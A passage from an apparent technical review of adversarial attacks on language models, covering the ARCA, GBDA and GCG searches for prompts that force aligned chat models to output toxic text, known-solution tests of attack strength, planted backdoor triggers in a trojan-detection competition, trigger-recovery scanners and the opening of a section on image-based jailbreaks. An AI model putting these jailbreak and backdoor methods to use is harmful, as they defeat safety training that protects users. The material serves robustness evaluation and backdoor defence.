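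Each PEZ step requires one forward pass, one backward pass and a search for the nearest tokens. Wen and colleagues ran 3,000 steps to find prompts that describe a given picture, so that an image generator would produce similar ones. They also searched for prompts that help a language model classify text. On movie reviews, GPT-2 Large, an openly available language model from 2019, reached about 81% accuracy with no added prompt, 88% with a PEZ prompt and 93% with a soft prompt. Restricting the search to real tokens lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In tasks like these, a prompt that is slightly off makes the picture only slightly less similar or the accuracy only slightly lower.

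### Averaged estimates in ARCA

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, set themselves a stricter task. They wanted to find prompts that make a language model produce a particular output exactly, so that developers could discover rare failures before releasing a model. Their algorithm is called ARCA, for autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent. Coordinate ascent means improving one position while holding the others fixed, then moving to the next. Each update has four steps:

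1. Put several random tokens, in turn, at the chosen position and compute the gradient for each.
2. Average these gradients.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by the linear estimate that the average gives.
4. Run the model on the highest-ranked tokens and keep the one with the best exact score.

ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens, whereas AutoPrompt takes a single gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging would approximate the loss better over the whole vocabulary, because a linear estimate gets worse farther from the token where the gradient was taken. The extra gradients require only one backward pass because the model can process all the random tokens as one batch.

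In the toy example, the gradient is −0.2 at the token 0.9 and 8 at the token 5, which average to 3.9. A positive gradient means that smaller values of e look better, so 0.9 now ranks above 5. The average also wrongly ranks the current token at 0 above 0.9, but the exact scores in the last step would correct that. Averaging still approximates a curve with a straight line, but it makes a good token more likely to reach the shortlist.

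ARCA can also search over prompt and output together, for instance to find a harmless prompt with any toxic completion. This makes gradients harder to use, because the gradient at an output token reflects only that token's effect on later tokens and is zero for the last token. ARCA therefore gets the probability of each possible output token from a forward pass and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the objective.

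To compare the methods, Jones and colleagues collected toxic comments of one to three tokens and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make GPT-2 or a larger model, GPT-J, produce them. On three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded, and GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-2. Because some comments may have no such prompt, Jones and colleagues also calculated the success rate over only the comments for which at least one run of any method had found one. By this measure, the success rates for three-token comments on GPT-2 were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. Because the output was fixed in this test, ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came entirely from averaging the gradients.

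Even these percentages overstate the share of existing solutions that each method finds, because a comment that has a working prompt is left out of the calculation if all three methods failed to find one. ARCA, probably the best of these methods at making a model produce exact text, still missed many short targets on a small model with no safety training.

### How much the gradient contributes

The early methods look weak by later standards. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four recent open models, using the same harmful requests and the same limit on computation, and ranked them by the lowest target-prefix loss each reached. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, and GBDA and PEZ also ranked low. GCG, which Ben-Tov and Sharif trace to subtle changes to AutoPrompt, had an average rank of about 4.5, and PAL, a later variant, ranked about 3.

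They also tested a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it picks which swaps to try at random. Its average rank was about 5, close to that of GCG. PAL did better than this random version, so the gradient does help, but random proposals with exact checks were nearly as good as GCG's proposals from the linear estimate. Image researchers treat a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack as a warning that a defence is masking its gradients. On text, a gradient-free attack can nearly match a gradient attack even without such a defence, because the gradient is accurate only for small changes that the attacker cannot make.

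### Flipping a label and forcing a reply

Changing a classifier's label is much easier than making a chat model begin its reply with a chosen string. A tester in early 2023 could have seen HotFlip, universal triggers and GBDA succeed against classifiers and wrongly concluded that text attacks worked on chat models too.

A classifier picks from a few labels, and the attacker often accepts any wrong one. GBDA's loss measures how far the correct label's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong label, and it falls to zero once a wrong label leads by a set margin. The correct label may have only a small lead to begin with. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the classifier gave a news story's correct topic a probability of 57%, and changing a single letter made it 95% confident in a wrong topic.

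To make a language model output a target string, an attack has to control a series of predictions rather than just one, making each token in turn more likely than tens of thousands of others. Jones and colleagues noted that their task allowed far fewer acceptable outputs than an ordinary attack on a classifier.

Search errors matter more when fewer texts would succeed. If many texts would fool a classifier, an inaccurate estimate will probably still lead to one of them, and one of GBDA's 100 draws will probably work. If only a few sequences in 10⁹⁰ produce the target, a poor ranking or a rounding error can make the search miss them all.

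The search is also harder when other text separates the adversarial trigger from the model's output. When Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, they placed the trigger before the user's text. They considered it impossible to force one specific output for every user, because a strong language model writes a grammatical continuation of whatever the user wrote. They instead sought output with similar content, minimizing the loss over a set of examples of the kind of text they wanted.

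Jones and colleagues avoided this problem because their prompts came directly before the output. In a chat, the template's fixed markers come between the two. Carlini and colleagues, who ran ARCA and GBDA against chat models in 2023, stressed that both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and that it is much harder to control a model's output with text that doesn't come directly before it.

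## How badly did the attacks available in early 2023 fail against chat models?

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues released an experiment, presented later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, that ran the automated attacks ARCA and GBDA against language models in a chat format. People had already talked ChatGPT into producing forbidden text with handwritten prompts, but such anecdotes are hard to study systematically. An automated search can run the same way on many targets and several models, so its success rates can be compared.

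### Harmless conversations and toxic targets

Each test paired a harmless conversation with a toxic phrase that the attack had to make the model produce. The conversations came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written exchanges between a person and an assistant. Carlini and colleagues cut each one off after a random number of rounds and added the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The toxic phrases were one to three tokens long. They came from a set that Jones and colleagues had built from online article comments judged toxic by at least half of the human annotators.

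The attacker could change up to 30 tokens and nothing else. Carlini and colleagues tried two positions for these tokens, which gave the model its text in one of two orders:

- In a distant attack: earlier conversation, attack tokens, the user's question, assistant marker, reply.
- In a nearby attack: earlier conversation, the user's question, attack tokens, assistant marker, reply.

The software generated each reply by always picking the most probable next token, and an attack succeeded if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. Carlini and colleagues chose toxic language over, say, dangerous instructions because a program can at least roughly check for it.

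"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested attacks on three models. GPT-2 had neither chat training nor alignment training. The paper describes LLaMA, Meta's open model of early 2023, as trained to chat but without any explicit attempt at alignment, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further training, as aligned to prevent toxic output. It didn't rerun HotFlip or universal triggers, because ARCA generalizes and outperforms them.

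### The success rates

| Model | Alignment training | ARCA, distant | GBDA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% ± 4% | 12% ± 3% | 84% ± 3% | 16% ± 3% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% ± 1% | 1% ± 1% | 61% ± 6% | 10% ± 1% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% ± 2% | 0% ± 1% | 8% ± 2% | 1% ± 1% |

On Vicuna, the only aligned model of the three, the best result was 8%. GBDA never got above 16% on any model. ARCA worked well on GPT-2, so its low scores on the other two models can't be due to a broken implementation or an impossible task.

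Carlini and colleagues did not find the low rates surprising. ARCA had scored under 40% on GPT-2 in the original tests by Jones and colleagues, where the attacker controlled every token up to the toxic phrase, and the chat format makes the task harder. However, Carlini and colleagues measured higher rates on GPT-2, 67% and 84%, probably because their test had looser rules. Jones and colleagues allowed prompts of two to eight tokens, required the phrase to come immediately after the prompt, and barred the prompt from sharing any token with the phrase, to stop the search from succeeding by copying. Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens, accepted the phrase anywhere in the reply, and described no ban on copying. It is therefore safer to compare the rows of this table with each other than with results from other papers.

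### Models with and without alignment

In the distant attacks, ARCA succeeded on 2% of targets for LLaMA and 6% for Vicuna, and GBDA on 1% and 0%, respectively. LLaMA had no alignment training, so alignment cannot explain why ARCA failed on 98% of the LLaMA targets.

This also means that Vicuna's 6% is not evidence that alignment protected it. If ARCA almost always fails on the unaligned model, it has hardly any room to do worse on the aligned one, and would have scored close to zero on Vicuna even if the alignment training had accomplished nothing. The paper's introduction calls the alignment of models like Vicuna "an effective defense" against existing attacks, but the distant results don't support crediting alignment.

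GPT-2 and LLaMA are both unaligned, yet ARCA's distant scores on them differ by 65 percentage points. Size may be part of the reason. Jones and colleagues used ARCA to search for prompts that a model would complete with the name of a US senator. It succeeded 72% of the time on a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and 58% of the time on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is also unaligned. That 14-point drop is much smaller than 65 points, though, and the models differ in more than size.

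The nearby attacks are more informative. Moving the attack tokens to after the question raised ARCA's score from 2% to 61% on LLaMA but only from 6% to 8% on Vicuna, a change within the margin of error. ARCA therefore scored 53 points lower on Vicuna than on LLaMA, a drop that could be measured only because the attack works on the unaligned model. The extra training that turned LLaMA into Vicuna evidently made ARCA less effective. GBDA also scored lower on Vicuna (1%) than on LLaMA (10%).

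The training may have caused that difference by removing the inputs that would have worked, or it may only have made them harder to find. As an invented example of the second case, the first token of a toxic phrase might start with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on LLaMA and 1 in 10 million on Vicuna, and each good token swap might triple it. Six swaps would raise LLaMA's probability to about 0.73, making that token the most likely one, while Vicuna would need about 14 swaps to reach even 0.48. A search that ran out of good swaps after ten would succeed on LLaMA and fail on Vicuna, although a better search would succeed on both.

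### The marker between the attack and the reply

Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for attack tokens that come directly before the output, so the attacker can write the first half of a phrase and let the model finish it. Many of the prompts ARCA found for GPT-2 worked this way, including a two-word description of Barack Obama's challenger that the model completed with the name Mitt Romney. In a chat, the marker for the assistant's turn interrupts the phrase. After "the capital of France is", a language model will almost certainly write "Paris". If the marker follows those words, the model has to begin a reply, which could be "Paris" but could also be "That's right" or "Are you asking". The attacker has to find tokens that influence the output across the marker, and across the question too if the attack is distant.

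The marker probably matters more for Vicuna than for LLaMA. The Vicuna Team (2023) calls LLaMA a base model in its launch post, which conflicts with the description of it as trained to chat. A base model has no special training on chat markers and treats them as ordinary text, so attacking LLaMA near a marker is fairly close to the task ARCA was built for. Vicuna was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and its developers computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each one, so all of that training was about what to write when the assistant's turn begins.

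If LLaMA was a base model, the gap between 61% and 8% reflects both learning the chat format and learning to avoid toxic language. The experiment did not include a model with the same chat training but no filtering of harmful content, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### How aligned was Vicuna?

Vicuna's developers warned in their post about the model that they had not optimized it enough to guarantee safety or reduce toxicity. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version for about $300 on some 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT, after filtering out some inappropriate samples. Their public demo used a separate OpenAI moderation tool to block inappropriate messages. Vicuna probably learned any tendency to avoid swearing mostly by imitating ChatGPT's replies.

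It is also somewhat unclear which version of Vicuna the experiment used. The link that Carlini and colleagues give for Vicuna leads to Stability AI's announcement of StableVicuna, which was trained further using reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly with a dataset of 160,800 human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. StableVicuna would count as more thoroughly aligned than the original. However, the results table labels the model "Instruct", and the paper elsewhere uses separate labels for instruction-tuned and human-feedback versions of a model, which suggests that they tested the original.

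All three models were small compared with the commercial chatbots of the time, and the targets were short toxic phrases. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well the same attacks would have worked against ChatGPT or on requests for dangerous information.

### Harmful and harmless targets

Another way to test for an effect of alignment is to compare harmful and harmless targets on the same model. If alignment training blocks an attack, forcing the model to produce a threat or an insult should be harder than forcing it to produce a sentence about football. The 2023 experiment used only toxic targets on its chat models.

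Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, made this comparison with a stronger search, the GCG attack of July 2023. They took 200 target texts from each of four sources and searched for 20-token prompts that would make the model reproduce a text exactly. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, this worked for 81% of the toxic texts, 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia, 40% of news headlines and 35% of sentences from corporate emails. On Llama-2-Chat of the same size, which Meta itself had aligned, the rates were 55%, 40%, 29% and 20%. The toxic texts were the easiest to elicit from both models.

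This doesn't prove that alignment had no effect, because the texts also differed in length and predictability. Short texts were far easier to force than long ones. On Vicuna, the success rate was 91% for texts of up to ten tokens and below 20% for texts of more than 22. The sources that were easier to force also tended to contain more predictable text. Toxic sentences could have been harder to force than harmless ones of the same length and predictability, and this comparison would not have shown it. But Llama-2-Chat had lower rates than Vicuna on all four sources, including the harmless ones, so it resisted more at least partly because it was harder to steer in general, not because it refused to say harmful things.

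Raising the prompt limit from 20 to 30 tokens also increased the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% for Llama-2-Chat. ARCA and GBDA already had 30 tokens in the 2023 experiment, so a tight length limit does not obviously explain their failures.

### Two explanations

Carlini and colleagues' low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that the attack was weak. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) gave the two explanations as "The attack is bad" and "The alignment worked". Grading mistakes don't plausibly explain the low rate, because the doubtful cases that Carlini and colleagues describe are replies that contained the toxic phrase but then took it back, and counting those as successes makes the rate too high.

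There was already some evidence that the attack was weak. Hand-written prompts were getting past the alignment training of commercial chatbots, so that training had not made them robust to every input. However, those were different models, and the prompts could be much longer than 30 tokens. ARCA's distant score on LLaMA is also suspiciously low. Thirty tokens are enough to write out a three-token phrase and ask the model to start its reply with it. An unaligned model would probably do so at least some of the time. If so, working inputs existed for more than 2% of the targets and ARCA missed them. This argument is weaker for Vicuna, which might well have declined, and the 53-point gap in the nearby attacks could partly reflect real robustness in that model.

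The percentages in the table are now outdated. In July 2023, a month after the experiment, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GCG had made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly. GBDA produced none. AutoPrompt, which ARCA had beaten in tests by Jones and colleagues, succeeded on 25%. That is well above ARCA's 8% in the chat experiment, but the two tests used different targets and settings. Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both this paper and the one that reported the chat experiment.

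No such attack was available in June 2023. Running ARCA and GBDA on more chat models would only have produced more low success rates, which could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues used known-solution tests.

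## Can an attack find an adversarial input that is known to exist?

A known-solution test runs an attack on a problem for which the tester already knows an adversarial input. If the attack finds nothing, the model's robustness cannot be the reason, because at least one working input exists. Testers can create such a problem by building a weakness into a model, or find one by thoroughly searching a small region for an existing weakness. Researchers used both approaches on image classifiers before language models.

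### Building a weakness into an image classifier

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed altering a defended classifier so that every test image has an adversarial version within the perturbation limit. Most of a classifier's layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into class scores. The test keeps everything except the last layer. For each test image, the tester does the following:

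1. Draw random images well inside the permitted region around the original, and label these and the original 0.
2. Draw random images on the edge of the region, as far from the original as the limit allows, and label them 1.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups without a single error, or skip the image if this proves impossible.
4. Run the attack from the defence's own evaluation on the new two-class network, starting from the original image.

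Every edge image is now an adversarial input, since it lies within the limit and gets a different label from the original. The attack passes the test for an image if it finds any adversarial input, even one the tester didn't sample. The defence's other layers are still in place, so gradient masking that blocked the attack on the original network will probably block it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the old ones, because very large or very small logits can make weak attacks fail.

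To check that the test is not so easy that any attack could pass it, the tester also tries random images from the permitted region, about as many as the attack makes queries. For an attack with 20 PGD steps, that means 20 random images. If the attack does not clearly beat random guessing, it probably performs poorly. The tester can make the test harder by labelling more inner images 0 or by moving the boundary between the labels closer to the edge images. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% on the original network. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks passed less often, while the strongest kept a perfect score.

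They then tested the evaluations of thirteen published defences, counting a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. Eleven of the original evaluations failed, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. For one of these two, the original attack scored 0.04. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack when they should have stayed fixed. Correcting this and running 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence included a detector that the original attack ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

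Four of the improved attacks that broke defences in the sample also failed the test. The adversarial images they found were still valid, and there were enough of them to refute the defenders' claims. But the attacks missed others, so an even better attack might reduce the measured robustness further.

### Searching a slice of the image space

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, left the network unchanged and looked for adversarial images by brute force. Trying every permitted version of a CIFAR-10 image is impossible, so they let the image change in only one to six directions. They divided each direction into evenly spaced steps and classified every image on the resulting grid. With six directions and nine steps in each, the grid has at most 9⁶ = 531,441 images. They also tried the same number of random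 images that vary only in these directions, and ran PGD restricted to the same directions.

They then counted an image as vulnerable if any method had succeeded on it, and measured the share of vulnerable images that each method found. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found all of them and the grid found 98%. On a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, PGD found 63% with a single start and 91% with 20 restarts, while the grid found 95%. The gap was widest in slices with six directions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and PGD with 20 restarts found 83%. Adversarial images still existed under the defence, but they were harder to find by following gradients.

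Twenty restarts closed most of that gap, probably because they cover a good part of such a small slice. In the full image space, the same defence blocked ordinary PGD much more effectively. A grid search also requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model does this if it always picks the most probable next token, and its possible inputs already form a finite list, so the tester does not need a grid.

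### Rare words on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force method to text. Picking a target word first and then searching for a context that produces it could take an impossibly long time, so they worked backwards from words that the model did produce:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, the prefix, which will come directly before the model's output.
2. Place many different sequences of N tokens in front of the prefix and record what GPT-2 writes next in each case. If there are too many possible sequences to try them all, sample a million at random.
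3. Keep the prefix only if GPT-2 nearly always writes the same thing but occasionally writes something else.
4. Make the rarest of the recorded outputs the target.

For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" opens a bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. A closing bracket would be a suitable target, since the tester has seen the model produce it, but only in unusual contexts. The attack receives the prefix "Barack" and has to find a sequence to put before it that makes the model produce the target. Any sequence that works counts, even if the tester never tried it.

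Carlini and colleagues fixed the probability of the target at 10⁻⁶, so about one random sequence in a million works. They built eight test sets with different target lengths and with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens under the attacker's control, and averaged the results. Working sequences are rare, but there are many of them. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token sequences, of which about 2,500 would work. With 20 tokens, the number is far larger.

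In some runs, the attacks could use more tokens than the original problem allowed. With five times as many, for example, an attack on a 10-token problem could use 50.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

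Every failure in this table is a failure of the attack, because each problem is known to have a solution. ARCA failed to find one in almost nine cases out of ten. With ten times as many tokens, up to 200 in the longest problems, it still failed in about seven out of ten.

Fixed text separates the attacker's tokens from the output, as in the distant attacks on chat models, and here it also makes a different word much more likely.

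### Comparing the attacks with blind guessing

The known frequency of solutions makes it possible to work out how well an attacker would do by guessing. If each random sequence works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent guesses works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A standard GCG run makes 256,000 queries. With the same number of guesses and p = 10⁻⁶, np is 0.256 and the chance of success is about 23%, twice ARCA's pass rate on the original problems. About 3 million guesses would solve 95% of the cases, because np would be 3 and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

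Brute force scores 100% in the table because the test includes only cases that brute force had already solved. A search with a million fresh random sequences would solve about 63% of them.

Whether ARCA did better or worse than guessing depends on how many times it ran the model, which Carlini and colleagues do not report. A guesser would need about 118,000 tries to match ARCA's 11.1%. ARCA, as Jones and colleagues published it, runs the model once per round for every shortlisted token at every free position, not counting gradient computations. With ten free positions, one round takes 320 runs if the shortlist has 32 tokens, so 118,000 runs would be enough for about 370 rounds. ARCA's gradients gave it an advantage over guessing if it stopped earlier than that, but guessing would have been the better method if it ran longer.

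GBDA can be roughly compared with random guessing. With the settings from its original experiments on classifiers, it tries about 1,100 candidates per attack, counting both the samples during optimization and the final draws. The same number of random guesses would solve only about 0.1% of the GPT-2 cases. If Carlini and colleagues used similar settings, GBDA's 3.1% success rate was nearly 30 times better than chance, but still very poor.

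The targets' true frequency is also uncertain. A word that turns up once in a million samples may actually appear once in 300,000 or once in 5 million, and choosing the rarest output favours words that are rarer than their measured frequency. If the true frequency were one in ten million, 256,000 guesses would solve only 2.5% of cases.

Zimmermann and colleagues include random guessing in their test for this purpose. Carlini and colleagues did not report a pass rate for random guesses with ARCA's budget, so readers cannot see how much ARCA's search contributed. Their main finding still holds, because ARCA and GBDA missed most of the solutions however many times they ran the model. Guessing works here because one sequence in a million is a solution. It would almost never succeed if the figure were one in a trillion, so it is no substitute for a better search.

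### What this means for Vicuna's 8%

Nobody measured ARCA's chance of finding an existing solution on Vicuna, so we can't infer from its best success rate there, 8%, how many targets had adversarial inputs. Dividing 8% by the 11.1% pass rate would give 72% of targets, but this is valid only if solutions were equally hard to find in both experiments. ARCA's chance of finding an existing solution depends heavily on the problem. It made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases for 67% of targets in distant attacks and 84% in nearby ones, compared with 11.1% of the rare words.

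The tests show that ARCA's failures are very weak evidence of robustness. Suppose a model has adversarial inputs for exactly 5 of 100 requests. An attack with a 95% chance of finding each one would miss all five about once in three million evaluations, while an attack with an 11.1% chance would miss all five 56% of the time. If the second attack finds none, the tester still has no good reason to believe that the model is free of adversarial inputs.

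Carlini and colleagues built their tests only on GPT-2 because brute force requires running the model so many times. They argued that GPT-2 is easier to attack than aligned models, so attacks that fail on it are unlikely to succeed on harder cases. This is plausible, since ARCA scored lower on Vicuna than on GPT-2 in the chat experiment. But a test on GPT-2 cannot show that Vicuna has adversarial inputs, so Carlini and colleagues left open whether aligned models are robust and only conjectured that a better text attack would break them.

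### Planted triggers

Another way to guarantee that an adversarial input exists is to train the model to respond to a secret string, called a trigger. The hidden behaviour is called a trojan or backdoor, and a saboteur could plant one in a model that others download. Testers who plant a trigger don't need a brute-force search to confirm that an adversarial input exists, so the method also works on larger models.

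The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a NeurIPS competition, did this on a large scale. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The organizers fine-tuned two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Each trigger made the model write the corresponding target string.

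Participants received the model's weights and all 100 target strings, along with the triggers for 20 of them as training examples. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Their method could use at most two days of computing on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, and could not change the model's weights.

The organizers scored entries in two ways, both based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU compares two texts by how many short runs of words they share, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts.

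- The forcing score, which the organizers called the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a string the participant submitted.
- Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organizers took the best BLEU score that any submitted string for that target achieved, then averaged these.

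If a participant found two of a target's ten triggers exactly and submitted nothing that resembled the other eight, recall for that target would be 0.2. Partial matches also earn some credit in the forcing score, so a score of 0.05 does not quite mean success on 5% of targets.

| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Universal triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
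| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

PEZ, GBDA and universal triggers almost never forced the target, though each target had at least ten strings that would do it. ARCA did much better but still missed most of them. In the table, GCG scores 0.068 with the published code and 0.987 with the winning team's version. An evaluation that reports only the name of its attack therefore gives little idea of how strong the attack was.

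Most participants reached forcing scores close to 1. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which try random changes and keep the best without using gradients, could force the targets. The older methods therefore failed because of weaknesses in the methods themselves.

The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the set-up. One team found a target's trigger much faster by starting the search from a known trigger for a different target, even if the two had nothing in common. This was possible because the organizers had supplied 200 real triggers, which someone attacking an ordinary aligned model would not have. Training a model ten times to produce a particular string probably also makes that string easier to elicit with other inputs. A high forcing score in the competition is therefore weaker evidence of a strong attack than the same score on a model without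 planted triggers.

### Forcing the behaviour without finding the trigger

The best recall score was only about 0.17. Random sentences in the style of the training triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some short word sequences with the planted strings by chance. The winning entry could make the model write nearly every target, but its strings were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences would have been.

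The reason is that many other strings also forced the targets, and a search that minimizes the target-prefix loss does not favor the planted one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives meant to single out the planted triggers, and none worked. On the development-phase models, a search that started at a planted trigger could easily change it into a string that scored better. The organizers tried to fix this in the final models by planting the triggers more firmly. Finding a better string then took more steps, but it was still often possible.

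When measuring an attack's strength, any input that produces the target counts as a success, even if it differs from the planted string. Carlini and colleagues use the same rule in their GPT-2 tests. Accepting only the planted string would count a valid solution as a failure because the tester did not know about it.

In an audit, it matters whether an attack finds the planted trigger or just another input with the same effect. Suppose a saboteur has trained a coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. An auditor runs a strong attack and finds a string of gibberish that also produces insecure code. The auditor still doesn't know which company is at risk, so they can't search the training data for the poisoned examples or check past conversations for the trigger. The string also isn't good evidence of sabotage, because strong attacks can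 force clean models to write many things, including random token sequences.

Other work confirms that a planted trigger is seldom the only string that works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also elicited harmful replies from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. Some strings that competition participants found may have worked because the model represented them internally much like a planted trigger, despite their different wording.

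Similar problems arose in TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that activates it, as arguably the programme's most successful approach to detection. However, Reese and colleagues also found that models can acquire exploitable weaknesses through ordinary training. They call these natural trojans, which are hard to distinguish from ones that somebody planted. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

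### Recovering a trigger without knowing the target

Participants in the 2023 competition knew what the hidden behaviour was, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor usually does not. Bullwinkel and others proposed a method for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The method relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples that planted the trigger.

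According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized training text. It then looks for recurring substrings and ranks them as candidate triggers, using signs in the model's output probabilities and attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. It needs no retraining. In tests, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

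The method mainly suits triggers that are fixed strings. If a backdoor responds to a topic or tone, there may be no recurring substring to find. A saboteur can also train the model not to respond to near misses, which removes clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, which activates only when the text has an obsessive tone. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

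When the researchers scored the 512 texts with their own method, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between a number and a line of arithmetic. An auditor who did not know about the backdoor would have had to recognize the question as the important result, and even then would have learned only the topic.

An auditor may sometimes be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activations to detect, almost perfectly, when a backdoor was about to take effect. But the models came from a controlled study, and a saboteur who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

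### What a pass proves

An attack that fails a known-solution test will probably overstate a model's robustness. Passing is weaker evidence that the attack is adequate, because it can pass for reasons that do not carry over to the real evaluation. Two of the thirteen image evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined passed despite being flawed.

In one case the attack itself worked, but the defenders had mistakenly set it to push images away from the label the network predicted, rather than from the correct label. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. The test could not detect this, because its two-class network labels every original image correctly. In the other case the test was too easy. Random guesses succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not find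 settings that made the test harder.

An attack can also pass the test by solving only part of the problem. When a defence includes a detector, an adversarial image has to fool the classifier without triggering an alarm. The detector may rarely raise alarms on the altered network, so an attack that doesn't account for it can still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial image that the detector does flag. An attack that doesn't account for the detector is unlikely to pass both tests.

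An attack that solves every GPT-2 test case can find rare contexts for one small model with no chat training, but it may still fail against an aligned chat model whose adversarial inputs are rarer or whose loss gives the search less guidance. A tester evaluating a chat model behind a filter also has to include the filter in the known-solution test. Otherwise the attack may pass with strings that the filter would have blocked.

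Making the tests harder does not remove this problem and can create the opposite one. If solutions are much rarer in the test than in the real model, an adequate attack will fail the test. Carlini and colleagues' choice of one in a million may be too strict for some targets and too lenient for others, and nobody can calibrate it without knowing how common adversarial inputs are in aligned models. They still proposed that future attacks should at least pass their tests before anyone uses them to measure robustness, a standard that neither ARCA nor GBDA met.

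## Why do image inputs make the same models easy to attack?

Carlini and colleagues also attacked aligned models through pictures. In 2023 OpenAI and Google were adding image input to their chat models, and researchers had built smaller open systems that worked similarly. Some of these contained Vicuna, the aligned model on which ARCA had succeeded for at most 8% of targets. Attacks that changed the picture instead of the text succeeded every time.

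### From pixels to vectors

A vision-language model is a language model with added parts that let it take pictures as input. In the open systems of 2023, a vision encoder, usually a ready-made network called CLIP, turned the picture into lists of numbers that summarize what it shows. A much smaller network, the projection, converted these lists into vectors of the same length as the language model's token embeddings. The language model then computed next-token probabilities from a single sequence containing these vectors and the embeddings of the user's words.

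In MiniGPT-4, an open system built on Vicuna, a picture becomes 32 such vectors. Each one takes the place of a token but doesn't have to match any row of the embedding table, so researchers call them soft tokens. The attacker can change them only by changing the pixels.

Every stage between the pixels and the reply is smooth. An attacker with the weights can therefore use the chain rule to compute how the target-prefix loss L changes with each pixel value:

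∂L/∂x = Σ (∂L/∂v) · (∂v/∂x)

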